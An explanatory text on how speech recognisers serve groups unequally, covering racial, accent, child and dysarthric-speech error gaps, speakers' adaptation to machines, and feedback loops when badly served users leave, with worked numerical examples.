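Companies rarely publish the recordings used to train their speech recognisers, so outsiders have to test the finished products on different groups of people to find out whose speech is missing. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) reports such tests of recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans.

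The recordings were interviews that linguists had made to study how Americans talk. The 73 Black speakers lived in Washington, D.C., in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina. The 42 white speakers lived in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, California. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups' clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 clips from each group, 19.8 hours in all.

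Every recogniser did worse on the Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The gap was wider among the worst transcripts, with more than half the words wrong in 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers'. Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

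The published standard errors, about half a point, treat the clips as independent, but the number of people matters more, as with the writers in MNIST. If individual error rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between the average error rates of groups of 73 and 42 people has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 16-point gap is still far too large to be explained by which individuals were sampled. But the interviews came from only five places, so differences between those places are harder to rule out.

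### The same words from different speakers

Speech recognisers of that time generally combined an acoustic model, which estimated how well the sounds fitted each candidate word, with a language model, which estimated how likely the words were to occur together. Either model could have caused the gap, because many of the Black speakers used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own pronunciation and grammar. One of them said "he a pastor", for example, where standard English has "he's a pastor".

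Vocabulary explained almost none of the gap between Black and white speakers. About 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used appeared somewhere in the output of Google's recogniser, compared with 98.6% for white speakers, so its vocabulary must have included them. To study grammar, Koenecke and colleagues used public language models such as GPT-2 as stand-ins for the companies' own. GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than the standard version, but overall it predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. This may be partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. Dialect grammar was also rare, with about one feature in every two clips, compared with seven features of pronunciation.

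The most direct test used 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", which Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The five recognisers' average error rate was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Since the words were identical, differences in vocabulary or grammar couldn't have caused this gap. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused it, probably because they had been trained on too little speech from Black people.

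The ratio between the groups' error rates was about two, slightly higher than in the full clips, but the gap fell from 16 percentage points to 10. The gap may have fallen because short, common phrases are easier to recognise whoever says them. These phrases also contain little dialect grammar, so the test does not show how much grammar contributed to errors elsewhere.

Identical wording doesn't remove the language model's influence either. For a recording $X$, a two-part recogniser looks for the words $W$ with the highest value of

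$$P(X \mid W)\,P(W),$$

where the acoustic model supplies the first factor and the language model the second. Suppose someone says a rare word, and the language model considers a similar common word 100 times as likely. If the speaker's pronunciation is familiar, the sounds might fit the rare word 1,000 times better, and the rare word wins by 10 to 1. If the pronunciation is unfamiliar, they might fit it only 20 times better, and the common word wins by 5 to 1. The language model is the same in both cases, but it does more damage when the acoustic evidence is weak. The recognisers in the audit made errors of this type, regularly turning "Humboldt" into "humble".

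A language model can also help by using the surrounding words to choose between words that sound alike. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), earlier research found that simplified consonant endings caused more errors than any other feature of the dialect. For example, "cold" without its d sounds like "coal".

The matched phrases also came from different recordings. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette, and human transcribers marked unintelligible passages in 16% of Black speakers' clips and 11% of white speakers'. Removing the doubtful clips hardly changed the results. Cassettes also can't explain the errors in Washington, where the interviewers recorded digitally and the median error rate was 31%, compared with 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt.

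The median error rate was only 20% in Rochester, where the recordings were also digital, and 38% in Princeville. Speakers used a feature of the dialect about once in 21 words in Rochester, once in 11 in Washington and once in five in Princeville. This pattern supports dialect as the cause, although Rochester had only 13 speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reports that a study of four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest also found the lowest error rates for white speakers, which weakens the case for region as the cause.

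### A better average and a worse result for one group

Training usually minimises the average error, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the speech. Cutting the error rate by 10 points for a group with 3% of the speech lowers the average by 0.3 points, the same as cutting it by 0.31 points for everyone else. A large model can often improve for both, but where they conflict, as when one group's "cold" sounds like the other's "coal", training favours the larger group. Choosing between finished models by their average error also favours the larger group.

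OpenAI's open recogniser, Whisper, is a real example. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of it on about 16,400 sentences that volunteers had read aloud for Common Voice, a public collection. Of these, 511 were read by people who described their accent as Indian. The last row of the table follows from the first two if all the recordings have about the same number of words.

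| Speakers | Share of recordings | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| Indian accent | 3.1% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| Everyone else | 96.9% | 12.6% | 10.7% |

Indian-accented speakers already had the highest error rate of the six accent groups with the medium model, and the larger model made it worse. The overall rate still fell, because

$$0.969 \times (-1.87) + 0.031 \times 5.8 = -1.63.$$

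The error rate for Indian accents could have reached about 71% before the overall rate stopped improving.

The larger model replaced fewer of the Indian-accented speakers' words with wrong ones than the smaller model did (8.3% compared with 10.0%), but it added far more words where nobody had said anything (9.6% compared with 1.5%). In one case it repeated "the 1st day of" over and over. About 43% of the added words came from such loops, so a small number of recordings may have caused much of the increase. Such a fault can go unnoticed because this group counts for little in the average, but that doesn't explain why the fault arose.

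Developers can instead minimise the error of the worst-served group. *CTC-DRO* (2025) describes a standard way to do this, called group DRO, which looks for

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the error rate of recogniser $f$ for group $g$. This makes a rare group's errors count as soon as that group is doing worst. But it requires developers to define the groups in advance and to have speech from each of them, so it does nothing for speakers who are missing altogether.

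### Dialect in current models

The best recent comparisons of Black and white speakers use Fair-Speech, a set of recordings from Meta. For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands, such as a request for a song. The word error rates below all come from these recordings.

| Recogniser | Tested by | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
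|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large, from 2020 | Ginjala and colleagues | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Ginjala and colleagues | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Ginjala and colleagues | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from 2026 | Ginjala and colleagues | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Meta, 29,800 hours of training speech | Veliche and colleagues | 6.3% | 14.2% | 7.9 | 2.3 |
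| Meta, over 2 million hours | Veliche and colleagues | 4.0% | 4.9% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on speakers from seven ethnic groups, and every model had its highest error rate on Black speakers. From the 2020 model to Qwen3-ASR, the error rate for Black speakers fell by four fifths. The gap in error rates between groups shrank by almost ten percentage points, but the ratio between those rates nearly doubled.

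The ratio between two groups' error rates can rise even if the gap between them stays the same. Suppose the groups have error rates of 15% and 20%, and 10 points of each rate come from difficulties they share, such as background noise. A recogniser that solves those difficulties has error rates of 5% and 10%. The gap is still 5 points, but the ratio has risen from 1.3 to 2. A recogniser can therefore have a high ratio because it has become good at everything except the rarer speech, while one that is bad at everything, like the 2020 model in the table, can have a low ratio.

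Some of these figures are uncertain. On the same recordings, Whisper-small's error rate for white speakers was 4.5% in Meta's test and 10.5% in the later one, while its rate for Black speakers was similar in both. The ratio of Black speakers' error rate to white speakers' therefore fell from 3.8 to 1.8. The two teams probably cleaned the text or ran the model differently. The tiny gap for Whisper-large-v3 may therefore reflect extra errors on white speakers rather than good results for Black speakers.

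Meta's second recogniser was also almost six times as large as the first, so data alone can't account for the improvement. Veliche and colleagues still estimated Black speakers' error rate at about twice that of white speakers when they used a regression that allowed for differences between individual speakers. The pooled figures of 4.9% and 4.0% may therefore make the remaining gap look too small.

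Veliche and colleagues, who collected the Fair-Speech recordings, explain that participants made up their own commands in response to broad prompts, so differences in wording could have affected the error rates. Ginjala and colleagues say instead that everyone read the same sentences, which would rule out wording as a cause. Gender could also contribute, because men had higher error rates than women and more of the Black speakers' recordings came from men.

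Recording quality seems a less likely explanation. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) adjusted Fair-Speech error rates for how loud the speech was relative to the noise. The ratio of error rates between the worst- and best-served ethnic groups rose by 15% on average instead of falling. The adjustment doesn't account for echo or distortion, which could still differ between groups.

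Natural conversation is much harder to recognise than voice commands. *Decoding disparities* tested four recognisers on patients talking with nurses at home. Amazon's general recogniser, the most accurate of them, had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. The 17-point gap is close to the one in the 2020 interviews, but the ratio between the two rates is only 1.5. Many errors came from fast or overlapping talk, where the program assigned words to the wrong speaker. The error rate was 86% for utterances of under five words. Such difficulties raise the error rate for both groups, which makes the ratio smaller.

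### Second-language accents

The longest comparison over time, *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 models released between 2021 and 2025. It tests them on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people reading English aloud, and avoids sets that the models' developers had used for testing. For each set, it measures the gap in error between standard American or southern British English and the accent with the highest average error.

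The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the model that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points, and in the other the gap grew again in the last few releases. Some of the latest models had gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech, so testing on scripted sentences makes the problem look smaller.

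With only 16 models, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about −0.5 or stronger to count as significant, so the gap may have shrunk somewhat in the other six sets too. But any such trend was unsteady. On one set of short sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the Whisper model released before it. MMS is a separate product, built to cover more than 1,000 languages, so the increase doesn't mean that an existing product got worse for its users.

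Metzger and colleagues attribute such jumps to how developers test. They counted 61 tests on English data in the models' technical reports. Only 12 took any account of accent, while standard American English was always included. A developer would therefore notice if a new model did worse on standard American speech, but might not notice a much larger decline for Nkore speakers.

Some models look better on Common Voice. The gap between Indian and American accents was 8.8 points with Wav2Vec2-large and 2.0 with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and the ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.3. But with Whisper-large-v3, the gap was 11.5 points and the ratio was 2.5. Common Voice is a popular public collection, so newer models may have had more chance to learn from similar recordings than from the sets Metzger and colleagues chose.

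Models that answer spoken questions directly have the same problem. In tests reported by *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for speakers with a general American accent and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both models were wrong nearly twice as often for the Mandarin-accented speakers. These figures can't be compared directly with word error rates, because a model can misrecognise a word and still answer correctly.

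### Children and people with speech impairments

*ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that recognisers trained mainly on adults do substantially worse on children. Children articulate less steadily, and their pronunciation and turn-taking differ from those of adults. In one test described in *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a system using Whisper had a word error rate of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five. The best word error rate for older methods on preschool children was 57.8%, but that was on different recordings and there was no figure for adults. Recognition of children's speech has clearly improved, but these results can't show whether the gap between children and adults has narrowed.

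Topic and recording conditions are unlikely to explain the whole difference. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) compared children with adults in the same conversations, and Whisper made markedly more errors on the children's speech. In one of the paper's two datasets, which contained autism assessments, error rates depended more on the severity of a child's symptoms than on whether the child was older or younger than eight.

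Speech recognition has improved more slowly for people with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech, than for others. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for people with dysarthria between 2008 and 2023, and by a factor of five for people without it. The ratio of the error rate for dysarthric speech to that for other speech therefore grew by two thirds. The difference in percentage points almost certainly shrank, though, since that only required the error rate for dysarthric speech to start at more than 1.2 times the other rate.

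In 2026 the gap was still large. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 systems on speech from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 13.4%, compared with 1.6% on recorded audiobooks. Newer versions of a system don't always recognise these speakers better. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Whisper-large-v2 had an error rate of 17.8% and its successor, large-v3, had 22.8%.

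Moure and colleagues also gave ten models a description of the speaker's diagnosis and manner of speaking. This made little difference or increased the error rate. In further tests on two of the models, a wrong description did about as well as the right one. Without training on slurred speech, these models apparently couldn't use a description of slurred consonants to recognise them better.

### Recruiting the missing speakers

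Until 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for training and testing recognisers on dysarthric speech had 22 hours of recordings from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, set out to record many more people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a past stroke. By April 2024 it had over 400 hours from 524 people.

Zheng and colleagues used these recordings for a competition in 2025. None of the test speakers were in the training data, and the organisers removed test sentences that also appeared there. Whisper-large-v2, with no training on the project's recordings, had a word error rate of 17.8%, and the winning entry had 8.1%. But the winner started from a different recogniser, NVIDIA's Parakeet, so the improvement wasn't all due to training on the project's speakers.

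Comparing one model before and after training avoids this problem. Moure and colleagues trained the model Voxtral-Small on speech from the project and tested it only on people it hadn't trained on. Its word error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained Parakeet on about 950 hours from over 1,100 of the project's speakers. On 41 new speakers, its character error rate fell from 12.2% to 6.1%.

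They also grouped 124 new speakers by how well Whisper, a separate recogniser, recognised their speech. The table gives Parakeet's character error rates on sentences that weren't in the training data.

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
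| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The speakers who were hardest to understand benefited most. The gap in character error rate between the top and bottom rows shrank from 49.5 to 28.7 points, and the ratio fell from about 22 to 16. This is a better result than scaling up general models has usually produced, but almost a third of the characters for the bottom group were still wrong.

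Part of the improvement may come from the model adapting to the project's recordings and transcription style rather than to impaired speech. Training a second copy of Parakeet on the same prompts, recorded in the same way by people without impairments, would measure this effect. The first row gives a rough estimate of it, because Whisper already transcribed those speakers well. If adapting to the recordings removed about 20% of errors for everyone, the rest of the 41% reduction in the last group would come from learning unfamiliar speech.

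Familiar sentences can inflate the benefit much more. For new speakers, training removed 84% of the errors on sentences that other people had said in the training data, but only 35% of those on new sentences. This is partly because many of the repeated sentences were short commands. Even after matching for length, Nguyen and colleagues found about 1.7 times as many errors on new sentences. Testing on new speakers is not enough if everyone reads from the same list, because the recogniser can learn the sentences on it.

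Training on more speakers has also helped with dialect. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a dialect classifier to find more recordings of African American English for training. This reduced the error rate on that dialect by 7.7% and the disparity with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms. If the disparity means the difference in error rates and the mainstream rate stayed the same, the original gap was only about a fifth of the dialect's error rate, so a 7.7% reduction was enough to close more than a third of it.

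Because all these tests were open-loop, they leave out how people change their pronunciation when a recogniser misunderstands them.

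## Speakers who change how they talk, and speakers who give up

When a listener mishears a word, most people repeat it more slowly and clearly, and they do the same with machines. In the 1990s Sharon Oviatt and her colleagues compared what people said to a computer before and after it appeared to misunderstand them. When people repeated themselves, they drew out the sounds, paused more often and for longer, and pronounced the words more carefully. Levow, in *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialogue*, studied more than 300 before-and-after pairs from users of a spoken dialogue system, who also slowed down and added pauses. Researchers call this hyperarticulation. It usually helps a human listener, but a recogniser may do worse on it.

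### Careful speech and a recogniser trained on fluent speech

For *On the Influence of Hyperarticulated Speech on Recognition Performance*, Soltau and Waibel recorded 81 people reading German words that their recogniser often confused, such as *Mut* (courage) and *Wut* (rage). A program then told the speakers that it had confused one word with the other and asked them to repeat the correct one. It chose these errors at random, whatever the person had said. On the 20 speakers set aside for testing, the recogniser got 80.5% of the words right in normal speech and 74.7% when they repeated words to correct the program.

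Individual speakers differed widely from the average. Twelve of the 20 lost 10.5 points on average, two gained 7.1 points, and the other six changed by less than five points. The twelve had stretched their sounds by 24% to 31%, depending on the type of sound, while the two who gained had hardly changed theirs.

An invented example shows how stretching can cause errors. German has pairs of words that differ mainly in the length of a vowel, such as *Stadt* (city) and *Staat* (state). Suppose short vowels last 80 milliseconds on average and long ones 140, both with a standard deviation of 20, and the recogniser has learned to put the boundary at 110. It then misclassifies 6.7% of the vowels. If a speaker stretches everything by 20%, the averages become 96 and 168 and the standard deviation 24. The recogniser then misclassifies 28% of the short vowels as long, and its overall error rate rises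 to 14.4%. Moving the boundary to 132 milliseconds would bring the error rate back to 6.7%, so the slow speech is as clear as before to a listener who allows for its speed. Real recognisers use many cues besides length, but exaggeration changes several of those too, including pitch and how people finish their consonants.

Developers can easily leave this kind of speech out of their training data without noticing. *Human-Machine Problem Solving Using Spoken Language Systems (SLS)* (Shriberg, Wade and Price, 1992) studied a system at the research institute SRI that answered spoken questions about flights. Most of its training speech came from earlier sessions in which a hidden person did the computer's work. That person made almost no mistakes, so users had little reason to get frustrated, and the recordings contained little frustrated speech. When people used the real recogniser, they began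 to separate their words and raise their voices. Among 13 users who spoke both naturally and with strong exaggeration often enough to compare, the error rate was higher on the strongly exaggerated utterances. But these utterances didn't contain the same words as the natural ones, and people may exaggerate most on requests that are hard to recognise anyway.

Asking people to speak naturally made them exaggerate less but did not clearly reduce recognition errors. Shriberg and her colleagues told 12 users not to overenunciate and gave another 12 no advice. The advised group had an average exaggeration score of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for the other group. Its word error rate was also lower, at 18.1% compared with 22.5%, but chance could explain that difference in such small groups. The advised users also hesitated more and left more words unfinished, which may have cancelled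 some of the benefit.

Training on exaggerated speech is a more direct remedy. In *Specialized Acoustic Models for Hyperarticulated Speech*, Soltau and Waibel built separate acoustic models for normal and exaggerated speech and used whichever fitted the recording better. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.2% on exaggerated speech and from 80.5% to 81.8% on normal speech, so the gap shrank from 5.8 points to 3.6. Part of the original loss therefore occurred because exaggerated speech was unfamiliar to the recogniser, like the crossed sevens that Census workers rarely wrote.

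### Evidence that exaggeration does little harm

A later experiment with three recognisers found much smaller effects. In *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections*, Vertanen had 24 people with no experience of dictation read sentences naturally, then read them again believing that a computer was trying to recognise them. But the program only recorded them and displayed errors that Vertanen had chosen in advance.

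People began to exaggerate their speech before the program had made any error on the sentence they were reading. Their first attempts in the second part took 18% longer than their natural readings, and the average exaggeration score rose from 0.09 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2. The habit therefore carried over from one sentence to the next, and perhaps knowing a machine was listening was enough to start it.

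Even so, none of the recognisers did worse on these readings. The word error rate fell from 22.5% to 18.5% with Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a commercial dictation program, and changed by a percentage point or less with Microsoft's recogniser and one from Cambridge University. People were reading the sentences for the second time, so practice may have made them more fluent and hidden some harm from the exaggeration.

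Errors increased when people repeated only a word or phrase. But Vertanen compared 698 pairs of recordings in which the same person said the same words normally and with exaggeration. Dragon did slightly better on the exaggerated versions, and the other two recognisers did slightly worse. Most of the trouble with short corrections therefore seems to have come from the missing context rather than the exaggeration. A recogniser given only "wasn't" can't use the rest of the sentence to identify the word.

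Missing context can't explain the German results, because those speakers said single words both times. But the German words were chosen because they were easy to confuse, and the recogniser had been trained mostly on continuous speech. Vertanen suggests that Dragon's training data may have included isolated or careful speech. So exaggeration seems harmful to some recognisers and harmless or mildly helpful to others.

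### Speaking to current devices

People change how they talk to machines even when the machines make fewer mistakes. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, both age groups used longer, higher-pitched utterances with a smart speaker than with a person. The device's error rate was 16.7%, compared with 50% in a similar earlier experiment.

The effect of such changes on recognition is less clear. Song, Rojas and Pycha (2025), in *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools*, had 21 Americans ask Amazon's Alexa to spell 120 words, once at their normal speed and once speaking fast. On difficult words, meaning rare words that resemble many others, Alexa's accuracy fell from 77.5% at normal speed to 59.8% at the fast speed. On common words that resemble few others, the figures were 89.7% and 89.1%. In an earlier experiment that Song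 and colleagues use for comparison, human listeners' accuracy on difficult words fell only from 90.0% to 85.0%.

Slowing down from a hurried pace therefore helps Alexa, but the experiment didn't include anyone speaking more slowly than normal. Earlier research cited in the paper found more errors for both very slow and very fast speech. Participants in the experiment said each word only once, even when Alexa got it wrong.

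A commercial recogniser also transcribed clear speech more accurately than fast speech in a test by Afkir and Zellou (2026), *Phonological complexity, speech style, and individual differences influence ASR performance for Tarifit*. They recorded 37 speakers of Tarifit, a language of northern Morocco, and ran the recordings through the recogniser with its language set to Arabic. In the clear condition, people spoke as if to someone who had trouble understanding them. For words beginning with two different consonants, the statistical model implies that a typical speaker's chance of having a typical word transcribed correctly was about 1% in fast speech and 2% in clear speech, so the recogniser was almost useless in both conditions. Words that begin with a doubled consonant, which Arabic doesn't allow, remained difficult for the recogniser even in clear speech.

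Neither experiment shows whether the old effect persists, because both use hurried speech as the comparison. Current recognisers were trained on far more varied speech than those of the 1990s, so they may handle exaggerated speech better. To find out, researchers would have to collect real corrections from people using a current recogniser, record the same people saying the same words naturally, and compare the error rates.

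### Effort that the error rate leaves out

Speakers can also adapt by choosing different words. Twenty-four of the users at SRI planned two trips each with the same recogniser, and their average word error rate fell from 20.4% on the first to 16.1% on the second. For the 11 users who started with an error rate of 20% or more, it fell from 31.3% to 19.6%. Their wording also became more probable under the language model, and they used fewer words missing from its vocabulary. Shriberg and colleagues think the users may have found phrases that worked and reused them.

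The drop of almost 12 points for these 11 users probably exaggerates what they learned. Anyone chosen for a bad first result is likely to do better the next time, because bad luck seldom repeats. The other 13 users seem to have got slightly worse. If the published averages cover all 24 people, the error rate of these 13 rose from about 11% to 13%. The average improvement of 4.3 points for the whole group is a better estimate of the benefit, since it doesn't depend on selecting users who started badly.

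For some speakers, adapting means giving up part of their dialect. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their use of voice technology. They sent in videos and answered questions about what had gone wrong and how they felt about it. Twenty-eight of them (93%) said they changed how they spoke to be understood. One spoke "real clear" and avoided slang, and another got different results when she didn't use her dialect.

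Two thirds of the participants said having to do this bothered them, and about half said it frustrated them. Of the 28 who answered a further question, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people from their racial group, and nine disagreed. Halcyon Lawrence, a researcher with a Trinidadian accent, similarly said in Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* that she could not negotiate with such devices unless she adapted her language patterns.

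Mengesha and colleagues chose people who had experienced errors and believed the way they spoke was the cause, so the 93% isn't an estimate for African Americans in general. The study had no comparison group, and white users who had trouble with voice technology might also have reported changing their speech. The researchers didn't measure the participants' speech, so the diaries can't show how much it changed or whether the changes reduced errors. The diaries are better evidence of how people experience the effort of changing their speech.

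This effort can make a recogniser look more accurate in a company's logs than it is on natural speech. Suppose it gets 10% of one user's commands wrong when he speaks naturally. It gets 30% of another user's commands wrong when she speaks naturally, but only 10% when she speaks carefully. If she always speaks carefully, the logs show the same error rate for both users, and a company that looks only at the logs would conclude that it serves them equally well.

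Counting completed tasks hides even more. Suppose both users speak naturally and try each command up to three times, with the same chance of failure each time. He eventually completes $1 - 0.1^3 = 99.9\%$ of his commands and she completes $1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\%$. The 20-point gap on the first attempt shrinks to 2.6 points, although she averages 1.39 attempts per command and he averages 1.11. If she opens the timer app herself instead, as some of Mengesha's participants did, the voice logs may not record the task at all. The logs also don't show the names and slang that people have learned to avoid.

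Logs can also make a recogniser look worse than it is. After each failure, the speaker may repeat the same difficult words, and some recognisers make more errors on exaggerated repetitions than on the original speech. To measure accuracy on natural speech, a company needs recordings of people who weren't talking to a recogniser, such as the interviews in the study by Koenecke and colleagues.

Surveys can measure some of the effort users put into being understood, which word error rates don't capture. SRI asked its users whether they had concentrated mainly on planning their trips or on making the system understand them. Among users of a fast but less accurate version, 33% said they had concentrated mainly on their trips, compared with 57% for a slower, more accurate version and 61% when a hidden person did the recognition. The difference was only marginally significant.

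### When badly served users leave

Mengesha and colleagues studied only people who used voice technology at least a few times a month, which excluded anyone who had given up on it. A company that trains on its current users' speech also misses these people. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models what happens when people leave because a system works badly for them and the developer then retrains it on those who remain.

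Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the number of users in group $k$ at round $t$, and $R_k(f_t)$ the error rate of the current recogniser for that group. The function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the error rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new users who join in each round. The size of the group in the next round is then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(f_t)\big) + b_k.$$

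The developer trains the next recogniser to minimise the average error across current users. A group that has shrunk counts for less in this average, so its error may rise, causing more of its members to leave.

For an invented example, take two groups of speakers, A and B, who pronounce some words in conflicting ways, as when one group's "cold" sounds like the other's "coal". The recogniser can't tell which group a speaker belongs to, and it has a single setting $\theta$ between 0 and 1 that favours one pronunciation or the other. In percent, the error rates are

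$$R_A = 2.7 + 30\,\theta^2, \qquad R_B = 2.7 + 30\,(1-\theta)^2.$$

If B makes up a share $\beta$ of the users, the average error is lowest at $\theta = \beta$. The recogniser therefore suits each group in proportion to its size. Suppose also that in each round, each group loses 3% of its users for every percentage point of error and gains 100 new users.

Group A starts with 600 users and group B with 400, so $\theta = 0.4$ and the error rates are 7.5% for A and 13.5% for B. Group A loses 22.5% of its users, or 135 people, and B loses 40.5%, or 162. After the new users join, A has 565 users and B has 338. The company retrains with $\theta = 338/903 = 0.37$, which is slightly better for A and slightly worse for B.

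| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 400 | 40% | 7.5% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 565 | 338 | 37% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 548 | 292 | 35% | 6.3% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 563 | 208 | 27% | 4.9% | 18.7% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 673 | 155 | 19% | 3.8% | 22.5% | 7.3% |
| In the long run | 1,111 | 123 | 10% | 3.0% | 27.0% | 5.4% |

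The error rate for B doubles while the average error falls by almost half. The total number of users drops at first but ends up higher than at the start. Judged by average error and total users, the company has improved its product, even though four in five of B's users now leave each round.

Even a small initial difference between the groups can grow. With about 327 users each, both would have an error rate of 10.2% and the numbers would stay the same. But if B had slightly fewer users, the difference would grow by about 14% in the next round, and B would eventually shrink to the same 10%. Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that retraining can make a system unfair even if it starts out equally good for two groups.

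Their remedy is to prepare for the worst mixture of users instead of the current one. The developer minimises the highest average loss that could result from reweighting the training samples within certain limits. If the limits are wide enough to cover a mixture made up only of the smaller group, this also holds down that group's error. Unlike group DRO, the method doesn't require group labels, because it gives more weight to whichever samples have a high loss. But noise or a wrong transcript can also cause a high loss, and the method will then give those samples extra weight too.

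Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on an autocomplete system for tweets. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used the system to copy tweets written in either African American or standard American English. They then said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used their answers to simulate many rounds of retraining. In the simulation, about 70% of the users assigned African American English stayed after ordinary training, compared with about 85% after training for the worst mixture. Retention among users assigned standard American English was only slightly lower after training for the worst mixture than after ordinary training.

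This is evidence that people's willingness to keep using a system depends on how well it handles their language. But the workers were copying other people's tweets, and saying you would stop using a system is easier than replacing it. The repeated departures took place only in the simulation.

The remedy has a larger downside in the invented example, where it leaves the company with 654 users in total instead of 1,234. Minimising the error of the worse-served group gives $\theta = 0.5$, and both groups settle at 327 users with an error rate of 10.2%. The total falls because B gains fewer users than A loses. Whether fairer training also benefits the company commercially depends on how strongly the two groups' needs conflict.

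### Conditions that prevent the spiral

The two groups' needs hardly conflict if the recogniser can infer a speaker's pronunciation of "cold" from the rest of the sentence. B's share of the training data then matters much less, as long as there is enough speech from B for the recogniser to learn the pronunciation.

Problems that both groups share also limit the spiral. In the example, both groups have a basic error rate of 2.7%, regardless of how the recogniser treats "cold". If this rate were above 7.5%, the groups would move back towards equal size, because most users who left would do so for reasons that affect both groups alike, and the equal numbers of new users would gradually restore the balance. A recogniser that improves on background noise for everyone could therefore become more prone to the spiral, unless it also gets better at handling the conflict between the groups.

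The feedback also stops if the training data don't depend on who is still using the product. A company could keep its original training set, give each group a fixed weight, or pay people from the smaller group to record new speech, as the Speech Accessibility Project does for people with speech impairments.

Finally, errors may not drive people away. Some have no practical alternative to a voice interface, and others value its convenience enough to put up with mistakes. At SRI, between 52% and 61% of users preferred the spoken system to looking up flights in a book, with no significant difference between the more and less accurate versions. But they used it for only about an hour, and most worked at the institute that had built it.

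The problem of missing data remains when users stay by changing how they talk. Retraining on their adapted speech can make the recogniser worse for newcomers, as with the pen users who learned to leave wider gaps. If everyone in B who remains learns to speak like A, $\theta$ approaches 0, and the error rate for a first-time user from B approaches 32.7%, higher than in the spiral of departures.

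## A muscle-signal wristband: training on thousands of people

A company launching a new kind of input device has no customers to learn from, so it must recruit people to supply training samples. Kaifosh and Reardon report that Meta recorded more than 11,000 people for its muscle-signal wristband, including 6,627 who supplied handwriting samples.

Muscles produce small voltages when they contract. Electrodes inside the band pick up these voltages through the skin, on 16 channels, 2,000 times a second. A neural network converts them into text or gestures such as a pinch or a thumb swipe. To write, the wearer holds the fingers together as if around a pen and forms letters on a table or a leg.

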